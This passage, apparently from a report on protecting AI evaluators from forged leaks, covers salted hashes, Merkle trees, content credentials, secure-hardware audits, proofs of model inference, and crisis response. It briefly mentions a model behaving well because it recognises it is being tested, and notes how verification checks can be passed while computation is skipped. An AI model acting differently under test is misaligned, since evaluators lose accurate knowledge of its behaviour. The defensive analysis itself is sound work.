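To prevent guessing, the evaluator adds a long random string, called a salt, to the full report before hashing it. Someone guessing the success rate would then have to guess the salt too. A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a computer trying a trillion a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. The salt should be part of the full report, so that a complete leaked copy contains everything needed to check it. If the leaker removes the salt, outsiders can't check the leak until the evaluator releases the salt, which makes guessing easy again.

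### Revealing one paragraph

With a single hash, the evaluator has to reveal the whole report or nothing. A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, removes this problem by combining many hashes into one. Suppose a report has four paragraphs, A, B, C and D. The evaluator gives each its own random string and calculates:

a = hash(A and its string), and likewise b, c and d

ab = hash(a and b)

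cd = hash(c and d)

root = hash(ab and cd)

The evaluator publishes only the root. If it later wants to prove what paragraph C contained, it releases C, C's random string, and the hashes d and ab. A reader hashes C with its string to get c, combines c with d to get cd, and combines ab with cd. If the result matches the published root, C was the third paragraph of the report when the evaluator published the root. The reader learns nothing about the text of the other paragraphs.

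The separate random strings are needed because the reader now has d. If d were the hash of paragraph D alone, and D were a short sentence with one missing number, the reader could find the number by guessing. Song's design puts a random string in each entry of its tree for the same purpose, though its entries are records of a model's calculations. Even in a report with 1,024 paragraphs, proving one takes only ten other hashes, or 320 bytes.

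If someone posted a fake version of a paragraph, the evaluator could release the real one and still keep its promise to hide the rest. This would not help if the evaluator had promised to hide that paragraph too, and it would not stop people from quoting selectively. The emails in the European Medicines Agency leak were individually authentic, so a Merkle tree of the agency's mail would have confirmed each email but would not have shown that their arrangement was misleading.

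### Content credentials

Content credentials are signed records attached to photographs, recordings and some documents. A camera or editing program records where a file came from, how it was edited and whether AI was involved, then signs the record in a way that ties it to the file. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

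*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), points out that a valid record does not prove that the content is true. The reader still has to decide whether to trust the signer. For text, the standard works only in formats that can hold the record, such as PDF and Office files. An institute could attach credentials to a PDF report but not to a test transcript that someone pastes into a post.

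Credentials are also easy to lose. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove them. A whistleblower's screenshot of a genuine report would therefore lack the institute's credentials, just as a forger's screenshot of a fake report would. Few files have credentials in the first place. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026), from a technical body for the news industry, found them in just 15 of 6,845 images. If readers came to expect credentials, genuine leaks would look more suspicious than they do now.

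Young and colleagues suggest adding an invisible watermark that helps software find the original record after someone has stripped that record out. They also warn of "reversal" attacks, which make real material look synthetic or synthetic material look real. For example, someone could use an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph, so that its label truthfully mentions AI and viewers dismiss the whole picture.

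*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) is much more critical of the standard. In one example, a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid. Another approved tool reported it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation.

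Golaszewski and colleagues replaced the date on a signed image and changed the location recorded in a photograph from a Google phone. The checking tools detected neither change. An image from the Arizona secretary of state's pilot programme passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. The researchers conclude that nobody should yet rely on the C2PA standard for journalism or legal evidence. Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, is more hopeful, but Young and colleagues agree that tools should show the public only results that deserve high confidence.

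### Was the test run as described?

Publishing the code and logs is the easiest way for an evaluator to show what it did. Readers can check the count of successes, look for faulty prompts and try the code on another model. But someone who invents a result can also invent the logs. Publishing a hash of the logs every evening would stop an evaluator from secretly rewriting Monday's logs after seeing Friday's results, though it would not prove that Monday's runs took place. Evaluators also have to keep some material private, such as test questions.

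A second evaluator can expose a fake result by repeating the test, sometimes without many runs. Suppose a forger has changed a success rate from 4% to 40%. The second evaluator runs the test 20 times and accepts the higher figure if the model succeeds at least four times. If the true rate is 4%, the model will succeed that often less than 1% of the time. If it is 40%, the model will fall short of four successes less than 2% of the time. Smaller changes are much harder to detect. Telling 3% from 6% with similar confidence would take roughly 800 runs.

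When two parties run the same calculation and get different answers, a referee can settle the dispute without redoing all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, 2026) presents such a protocol for two competing servers. The basic idea is to keep halving the stretch of calculation that contains the first disagreement. A dispute over a million steps would take about 20 rounds, after which the referee would check a single step. However, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) notes that ordinary AI software can give slightly different results depending on how it groups requests and orders its sums. Even if both parties are honest, one such difference can change a word in the output and then everything after it.

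The second evaluator also needs the same model. A developer may have updated it, or a company that passes requests on to developers may have substituted a cheaper one. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a write-up from the research group FAR.AI, notes that modifying a model can invalidate its evaluation results, and that proof of which version is running would let an auditor detect the change. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that takes little computation, based on compact fingerprints of a model's intermediate calculations. But as Song points out, such methods require the checker to have the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), which companies like Anthropic and OpenAI keep secret.

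### Audits inside protected hardware

Some chips can run a program in a sealed area whose memory is encrypted, so even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what happens inside. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the exact software it is running. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses these two features to let a developer and an evaluator who distrust each other carry out a test together.

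The developer sends its encrypted model to the sealed area, and the evaluator sends its encrypted test code and questions. The system inside hashes all of them, runs the test, then signs a statement linking the hashes to the score and publishes it in a public log. This keeps the questions hidden from the developer and the weights hidden from the evaluator. If the developer later runs the model in another sealed area, a customer can check that a reply came from the tested model.

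Schnabl and colleagues tested their prototype with a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on three benchmarks with 500 prompts each. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $5.80, compared with 12 cents for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip, and the prototype was about 110 times slower. Most of the extra cost came from using general-purpose processors. They expect protected graphics chips to reduce the overhead to about five times, but had not built that version. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test and the uncompressed one scored 58.9%, so a signed score may not apply to the full model.

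Everyone involved has to trust the maker of the protected hardware, which in this case was Amazon. Researchers have found several ways to attack such systems. Running the audit on hardware from several makers would make a false result harder to produce, but a failure in any one of the systems would expose the secret weights and questions.

### Proofs of a model's output

A cryptographic proof can show that a calculation was done correctly without relying on a chip maker. Some of these proofs, known as zero-knowledge proofs, also hide the inputs. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of someone who runs a program that adds two secret numbers, then publishes the answer, 5, with a proof. Anyone can confirm that the program produced 5 without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

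For a language model, the secret input is the model's weights. The provider first publishes a commitment that fixes the weights, much as a salted hash fixes a report. To prove that a reply came from those weights, the provider records the steps of the calculation in a code that spreads any mistake across much of the record, and commits to the record with a Merkle tree. The checker then examines a few places in the record that the provider could not predict. A false record would almost certainly fail this check.

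In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described the best such proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, published on 2 November 2026, introduced a much faster prototype called FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers from institutions including EPFL in Switzerland and MIT.

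Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reported that one Nvidia H100 chip proved about 110 tokens a second. Proving took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, or 94 times when compared with a heavily loaded system. A proof for 1,024 tokens was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it in about 17 seconds. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

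FlashProve has important gaps. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) noted that it accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request. Solberg, who works on a competing system, found that by default a proof covers only one token, the model's most likely next one. An optional setting checks a whole reply, but less strictly, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short as a valid shorter reply. Anthropic described the work as "intermediate progress". It used machine-checked mathematics to prove the method sound, but does not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match.

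Solberg's own system, Sable, proves every token of a reply. On one graphics chip, proving 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese model with 32 billion parameters, took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents. Proving the tokens took 41 to 50 times as long as producing them. At this price, an evaluator could prove five million tokens, in pieces of that length, for about $80. But Sable does not hide the weights, and Solberg estimates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

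Both systems prove that an output came from a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because the usual arithmetic involves rounding that is hard to reproduce exactly. Sable's version chose the same most likely token as the original model only 86.3% of the time, although whole-number versions of related models scored within two percentage points of the originals on two standard tests. To prove its results, an evaluator would have to test the whole-number version, and customers would have to use that version too.

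Song avoids this problem by letting the provider run the model normally and then checking random parts of the calculation. If half the parts are bad, 20 random checks will miss them all about once in a million times. If only a tenth are bad, they will miss them all about 12% of the time. Song therefore sets a threshold, and at the default setting a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. A stricter setting requires more checks and therefore more computation. The most complete test so far used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and took about seven and a half minutes.

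These proofs would be most useful for confirming that an evaluator tested the same model that customers use, since the evaluator and customers could check replies against the same commitment. They are less useful for long tests of AI agents. Sable reached 16,384 tokens, but an agent that spends hours attacking a simulated network can produce far more. The proof also covers only what the model did. If somebody fed the agent false information through its tools, a proof could still show that the model's response was computed correctly from its weights.

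Zero-knowledge proofs might also help an evaluator answer a forged leak. If the full report is in a Merkle tree, the evaluator could in principle prove that a hidden paragraph does not contain a particular sentence, without revealing the paragraph. The forger could still reply that the report makes the same point in different words.

### Unsigned leaks and stolen accounts

Genuine leaked documents usually lack a digital signature, though emails are a partial exception. Many mail servers automatically sign outgoing messages to combat spam, and researchers used those signatures to verify some of the emails stolen from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman in 2016. An institute could sign all its internal drafts and messages, but thieves could then publish the most damaging ones with proof that they were genuine.

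Signatures and official accounts also fail as proof when someone else gets control of them. At 4:11 p.m. on 9 January 2024, a post on the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) falsely announced that the SEC had approved investment funds that hold bitcoin. According to the Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced to 14 Months*, Eric Council had used a fake identity card to take over the phone number linked to the account, and his accomplices wrote the post.

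The SEC (2024) said the intruder used the phone number to reset the account's password. The account had no second login check, because staff had asked X to switch it off six months earlier after having trouble logging in. SEC chairman Gary Gensler corrected the post from his own account after 15 minutes, and the SEC corrected it on the hijacked account 16 minutes after that. Fortune (2025) reported that bitcoin rose from about $46,730 to just under $48,000, then fell to about $45,200.

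The false announcement was believable because investors expected the decision, and the SEC approved the funds the next day. Traders could have checked the SEC's website, where the agency publishes its decisions before repeating them on social media. The hijackers controlled the account but not a signing key, so a separate signature would also have helped, but only if traders had software that checked for it within those 15 minutes.

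Someone who stole an institute's signing key could sign a forged evaluation that passed every check until the institute revoked the key and readers' software detected the revocation. Software did not always do so with the Nikon certificate. Revocation also casts doubt on genuine reports signed with the same key unless the institute can prove that it signed them before the theft, so a trustworthy date is almost as important as the signature.

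None of these tools would detect a badly designed test. Protected hardware would sign a benchmark score even if the answer key contained errors. Proving that the models wrote every word attributed to them in AISI's July hacking test would not have revealed that the prompt was faulty in some runs. A model that behaves well because it has recognised the test could also get a result that is authentic and unaltered but misleading. People who read the method closely or design a different test have a better chance of noticing these problems.

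## How institutions can prepare and respond

The OPCW took four days to explain the Salisbury control sample, largely because of rules it had adopted long before Lavrov's speech. An institute's options during an attack depend on what it has already published and what its agreements let it say. The institute also has to address fair criticism in advance, because attackers can use a real undisclosed conflict of interest instead of inventing one.

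### Rules on independence

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 sets five minimum conditions for placing evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators should be independent and keep full control of what they write. Each company should admit several of them and let them say where they disagree. They should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies should not punish them for unflattering conclusions, and their funding should be secure enough to survive such conclusions. Finally, evaluators should have the same access as a company's own senior risk staff.

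Protection from retaliation would address the criticism that Anthropic could expel METR, but the letter is not binding. Several signatories also run organisations that would benefit from the access, although others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, do not.

Evaluators complete a checklist under the Forum's standard, AEF-1, but Bak-Coleman found that it omits conflicts of interest that scientific journals routinely ask about. Evaluators state whether anyone on the project also works for the tested company or a direct competitor, so someone who left OpenAI last month could truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

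One evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and METR still answered no. METR disclosed the talks in its report, and AEF-1 has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, but none of its specific questions covers job offers. The standard is also lenient about competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would still allow it to do the work. American heart specialists have stricter rules, which bar experts with ties to a competing drug's maker from voting on the recommendations affected.

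Disclosure alone can make advice worse. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with the help of advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid more when the person's estimate was high suggested about $20 when their conflict of interest was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed, perhaps because they felt the other person had been warned. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to offset the increase.

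Evidence from a task involving coins in a jar may not apply to safety evaluations, where professionals have reputations to protect. Still, disclosing a conflict of interest answers an accusation of secrecy better than an accusation of bias. To address the accusation of bias, METR could remove anyone discussing a job with a company from the project assessing that company. This would strain such a small organisation, but it would remove the conflict, which disclosure in an appendix cannot do.

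### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture on 18 September, the day the Forum published its letter. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Spread evenly, that would be at least $200 million a year each, more than twice AISI's budget.

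Accenture and Anthropic already had close ties. In December 2025, Accenture announced a business group of about 30,000 people who would be trained to use Anthropic's Claude models (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Anthropic said it was becoming one of Accenture's "select strategic partners". According to Stanciuc, Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

The Forum's letter allows a company to pay its evaluator if the payment does not depend on the findings. But it rules out evaluators that have other significant business with the company, as Accenture clearly does. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture may be big enough to meet them, but it still has a valuable partnership to protect. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, but this won't make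 Accenture more independent until somebody sets up such a fund.

The best evidence for pooled funding comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a 2013 study, Esther Duflo and three other economists randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system. Those plants could no longer choose their auditor, a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the economists changed several things at once, the study does not show how much of the improvement came from pooled funding alone. It is also easier to repeat a measurement of factory smoke than one of an AI model's behaviour.

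An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common assessment fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would start. No single company could then cut off an evaluator for a bad report, but the companies could still shrink the fund together. American nuclear regulation avoids this weakness by charging power companies compulsory fees, which cover most of its cost. The government also employs the inspectors at each plant and limits how long they stay there. The EU may have a chance to consider something similar, since the European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations.

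### Terms of access

METR adopted a new policy on working with companies in October 2026. Anthropic no longer had the veto it had held over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, and it could redact only non-public information. METR could also say whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

This answers a fair criticism, because a company can no longer suppress an unwelcome review. It also lets METR respond to claims that Anthropic suppressed METR's conclusions. But METR still decides which redactions are important enough to mention. In its pilot with four companies, METR left out some interesting supporting details without noting each removal, and called the choice subjective. It also acknowledged that needing good relationships with companies had affected the pilot's design, including the offer of a "silent exit".

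Evaluators could also ask developers to agree in advance that, if someone publishes a supposed extract from a confidential report, the evaluator can say within a few hours whether it is genuine. A developer might refuse, because once the evaluator had denied several forgeries, declining to comment on another extract would confirm that it was genuine. As a compromise, a committee such as Byrne's could hold the full report and answer for both the evaluator and the developer.

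Evaluators can also write reports that are harder to misrepresent. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they confirm or refute developers' specific safety claims and publish the results. A forger would find it harder to alter a published list of claims and verdicts than to misrepresent a long, general judgement. But such a list requires developers to make precise claims, and Cotra argues that they mostly don't. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to state what a test is for and which contexts its results apply to. Putting this in the first sentence would make it less likely to be cropped out of a screenshot.

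### The first hours of an attack

When an alarming document appears, people need to know where to check whether it is real. An institute can keep one official page that lists every publication with its date and signed hash, and post results there before announcing them anywhere else, as the SEC does with its decisions.

The page is useless for confidential work, so the institute also needs contacts at each developer and at other institutes who can answer at night, and it should confirm their phone numbers beforehand. Governments already have a possible channel in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The network exists to improve the science of testing, but the same officials could agree on how to check a suspicious report.

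METR (2026) gives its staff standard replies to sensitive questions. If staff give the same reply whether or not a rumour is true, reporters can't treat a refusal to comment as confirmation. This works only if staff use the replies every time, even when a denial would be harmless.

The first public statement should separate what the institute knows, what is false and what it has not yet checked. For a forged AISI leak, it might read: "We tested this model in March. The 40% figure is false. We do not yet know whether the other pages came from our systems." With the third sentence, the institute avoids having to withdraw a denial two days later. METR did something similar in August when it described its security incidents. It said an initial scan had found no evidence of AI agents hacking outsiders during its tests, and promised a fuller account.

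Emmanuel Macron's campaign had prepared for a leak before the 2017 French presidential election. Stolen emails appeared on the Friday evening before the vote. A few minutes before a legal ban on campaigning began at midnight, the campaign announced that the leak mixed real and false documents. The election authorities asked the press not to publish the contents, and most French outlets held back. Macron won easily, as polls had predicted, so the result does not prove that the response worked. Campaign staff had also fed false information to the hackers. An institute should not copy that tactic, because it would be circulating forgeries and could no longer say that it never makes them.

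The British government's communications service offers a more general method called RESIST, published in 2019 and revised in 2021. Its six steps are to recognise false or misleading material, get early warning of it, gain insight into the situation, analyse its likely impact, communicate strategically and track whether the response worked.

If a fake AISI report claimed that a model had escaped its developer's control, AISI's staff would first look for signs of deception, such as altered content or a disguised source. Routine monitoring might already have found the document while only a few accounts were sharing it. The staff would then work out who was repeating the claim and why those people believed it. They would also estimate the harm, because a document seen by three hobbyists might need only a note to the press office, while one in a minister's briefing would need a phone call within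 minutes. After responding, they would check whether the minister's office had read the correction.

RESIST's most useful feature is that it puts an assessment of harm before the decision to speak. However, no well-known trial has compared departments that use this management procedure with departments that do not. The existing evidence is mainly for some of the measures it recommends, including warnings and corrections.

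### Do warnings and corrections work?

Psychologists use the term "inoculation" for warning people about a misleading argument, and explaining why it is wrong, before they meet it. Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested this on 2,167 Americans in a study published in 2017. Telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming raised their estimate of the consensus by about 20 percentage points. This gain disappeared when people also saw a petition that claimed 31,000 dissenting scientists had signed it. A general warning about misleading tactics preserved 6.5 points of the gain. A detailed warning, which explained that some signatures were fake and that very few signatories were climate scientists, preserved about 13.

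Warnings have smaller effects outside the laboratory. In a study reported in 2022, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues ran short videos about manipulation techniques as advertisements on YouTube. Viewers who answered a test question within a day were about 5% better at recognising the techniques. In five later experiments with 11,759 people, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues found that written and video warnings could remain effective for a month, and that reminders helped.

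General warnings about disinformation can make people distrust accurate information too. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of games that teach people to spot fake news, and concluded in 2023 that players had become more suspicious of both true and false stories. If an institute told officials to distrust alarming AI reports, it might protect them from forgeries but also lead them to ignore its own warnings. It would do better to describe a particular trick, for example by telling legislators that it never sends confidential findings by unsolicited email.

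In a 2021 study with 2,683 participants, Nadia Brashier and colleagues tested whether labelling headlines as true or false works best before, during or after reading. Labels shown after reading reduced mistakes in judging the headlines a week later by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for labels shown during reading and 5.7% for labels shown before. The labels lacked the explanation that made van der Linden's detailed warning effective, so the two results are compatible.

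The effects of corrections often last for weeks, but they can fade. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Britain, Nigeria and South Africa. On average, a fact-check reduced belief in a false claim by 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. John Carey and colleagues found in 2022 that the benefits of fact-checks about Covid-19 faded within weeks in the United States, Britain and Canada. An institute should therefore repeat an important correction, particularly just before officials make a decision that depends on it.

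In experiments published in 2020, Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and Matthew Chadwick found little reliable evidence that a denial spreads a false claim to people who had not heard it, which some communications staff fear. The better reason to ignore a minor rumour is that answering it takes time that staff could spend on tests.

### Attribution and honest mistakes

An institute can often show that a document is false long before anyone knows who made it. It should announce that the document is false without waiting to identify the forger, and it should not guess who is responsible, because a wrong accusation gives the forger's supporters a legitimate complaint.

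Attackers can plant false evidence of who they are. During Alabama's 2017 special election for the US Senate, a secret project by Democratic sympathisers created accounts that appeared to be Russian and had them follow the Republican candidate, Roy Moore. Journalists reported that Russian accounts were backing Moore. The head of New Knowledge, a company that investigated disinformation, took part, but described his role as a small experiment. In an internal report that *The New York Times* obtained the next year, the project boasted of a "false flag" operation.

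Even an honest company may favor evidence that suits it when it investigates attacks on itself. OpenAI, which was in that position with the China-linked accounts, could let outside researchers examine the prompts under a confidentiality agreement and publish their own conclusion, including how sure they were. Facebook did something like this when it shared lists of suspicious accounts with groups such as Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory before removing them. The researchers were free to disagree with Facebook publicly, although they could not see all of its internal data.

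After the attack, the institute should publish the forged document beside the real one, with the changes marked, if its agreements allow. Otherwise it should explain what it has withheld and who has checked the original. It should also correct its own mistakes just as visibly, even though this can reduce trust. A 2023 study by Julia Freitag and colleagues found that when news outlets corrected their errors, readers' beliefs became more accurate but their trust in the outlet fell. An institute that hides an error to preserve trust risks losing much more of it if a thief or a former employee reveals the error later.

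### Handling a leak

Journalists and officials who receive a supposed leak should first confirm where it came from through a source independent of the person who supplied it. In 1983 the German magazine *Stern* had experts compare the handwriting in Adolf Hitler's supposed diaries with other samples. Some of the samples were by the same forger, so they matched. For a leaked evaluation, the independent source might be the developer's own logs or an employee whom the reporter found independently. Each important page needs its own check, in case someone has altered a real document.

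The next step is to ask the supposed author, using contact details from an earlier conversation or an official directory, not the document itself. A failure to reply or object does not confirm that the document is real. In September 2004 CBS News broadcast memos that criticised President George W. Bush's service in the Air National Guard decades earlier. The supposed author was dead, but CBS had shown copies to the White House that day and was reassured when officials did not dispute them. The officials had no way of knowing whether the memos were real. Twelve days later CBS apologised, and the man who had supplied the memos admitted lying about where he got them.

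A reporter's question should be narrow enough for an evaluator bound by confidentiality to answer. METR, for example, may be unable to discuss a test of an unreleased model but free to say that it has never used the method the document describes. If the reporter can't get even a narrow answer, they can wait, or publish only the parts that have independent support. If the document describes a danger to particular people, the reporter can warn them privately in the meantime.

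An official who has to act before the checks are complete should choose steps that are easy to reverse. The government could ask a developer to preserve its records and delay giving a model to new customers for 48 hours while CAISSI repeats the test. Any stronger order could expire automatically unless someone confirmed the evidence. In June 2026, the government gave its order on Anthropic's models before doing its checks. Reversible steps are not always enough. A model that is already attacking a hospital's network needs to be stopped immediately, but in that case the hospital can usually confirm the attack.

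### What an institute should leave alone

All these measures could give an institute more power over its critics. Staff who spend their days looking for disinformation may start to see it in ordinary complaints, and a true complaint can lose credibility if someone respected labels it a conspiracy theory.

In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that Covid-19 did not have a natural origin. They declared no competing interests. Peter Daszak, who had organised the statement, ran a group that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory at the centre of the suspicions. *The Lancet* published a fuller disclosure from him 16 months later. The virus's origin is still disputed, and many scientists think it was natural. By condemning the question so early, the signatories made it harder to ask. When Daszak's ties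 became widely known, people had a reason to doubt the scientists' other statements too.

An AI institute should answer only factual claims about its own documents, tests, money and staff, where it has records that can settle the matter. It should not try to correct opinions about whether AI is dangerous or whether evaluators deserve their influence. It should use the word "forged" only when it can identify what someone forged, and "disinformation" only when it has evidence that the speaker knew the claim was false. Usually, it need only say that a figure is wrong and give the right one.

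An institute should stay out of decisions about what others may publish. It can reasonably ask a platform to remove an account that impersonates it, but not to remove a critic, and it should publish every request it makes. Critics of the Election Integrity Partnership exploited its reports to social media companies for years.

An institute should send complaints about its own conduct to someone outside its press office who has the power to investigate and publish the result, even during a hostile campaign. If a fake newsroom like Acutus accurately reported that an evaluator was negotiating for a job with the company under assessment, the institute would have to both expose the newsroom and investigate the evaluator.
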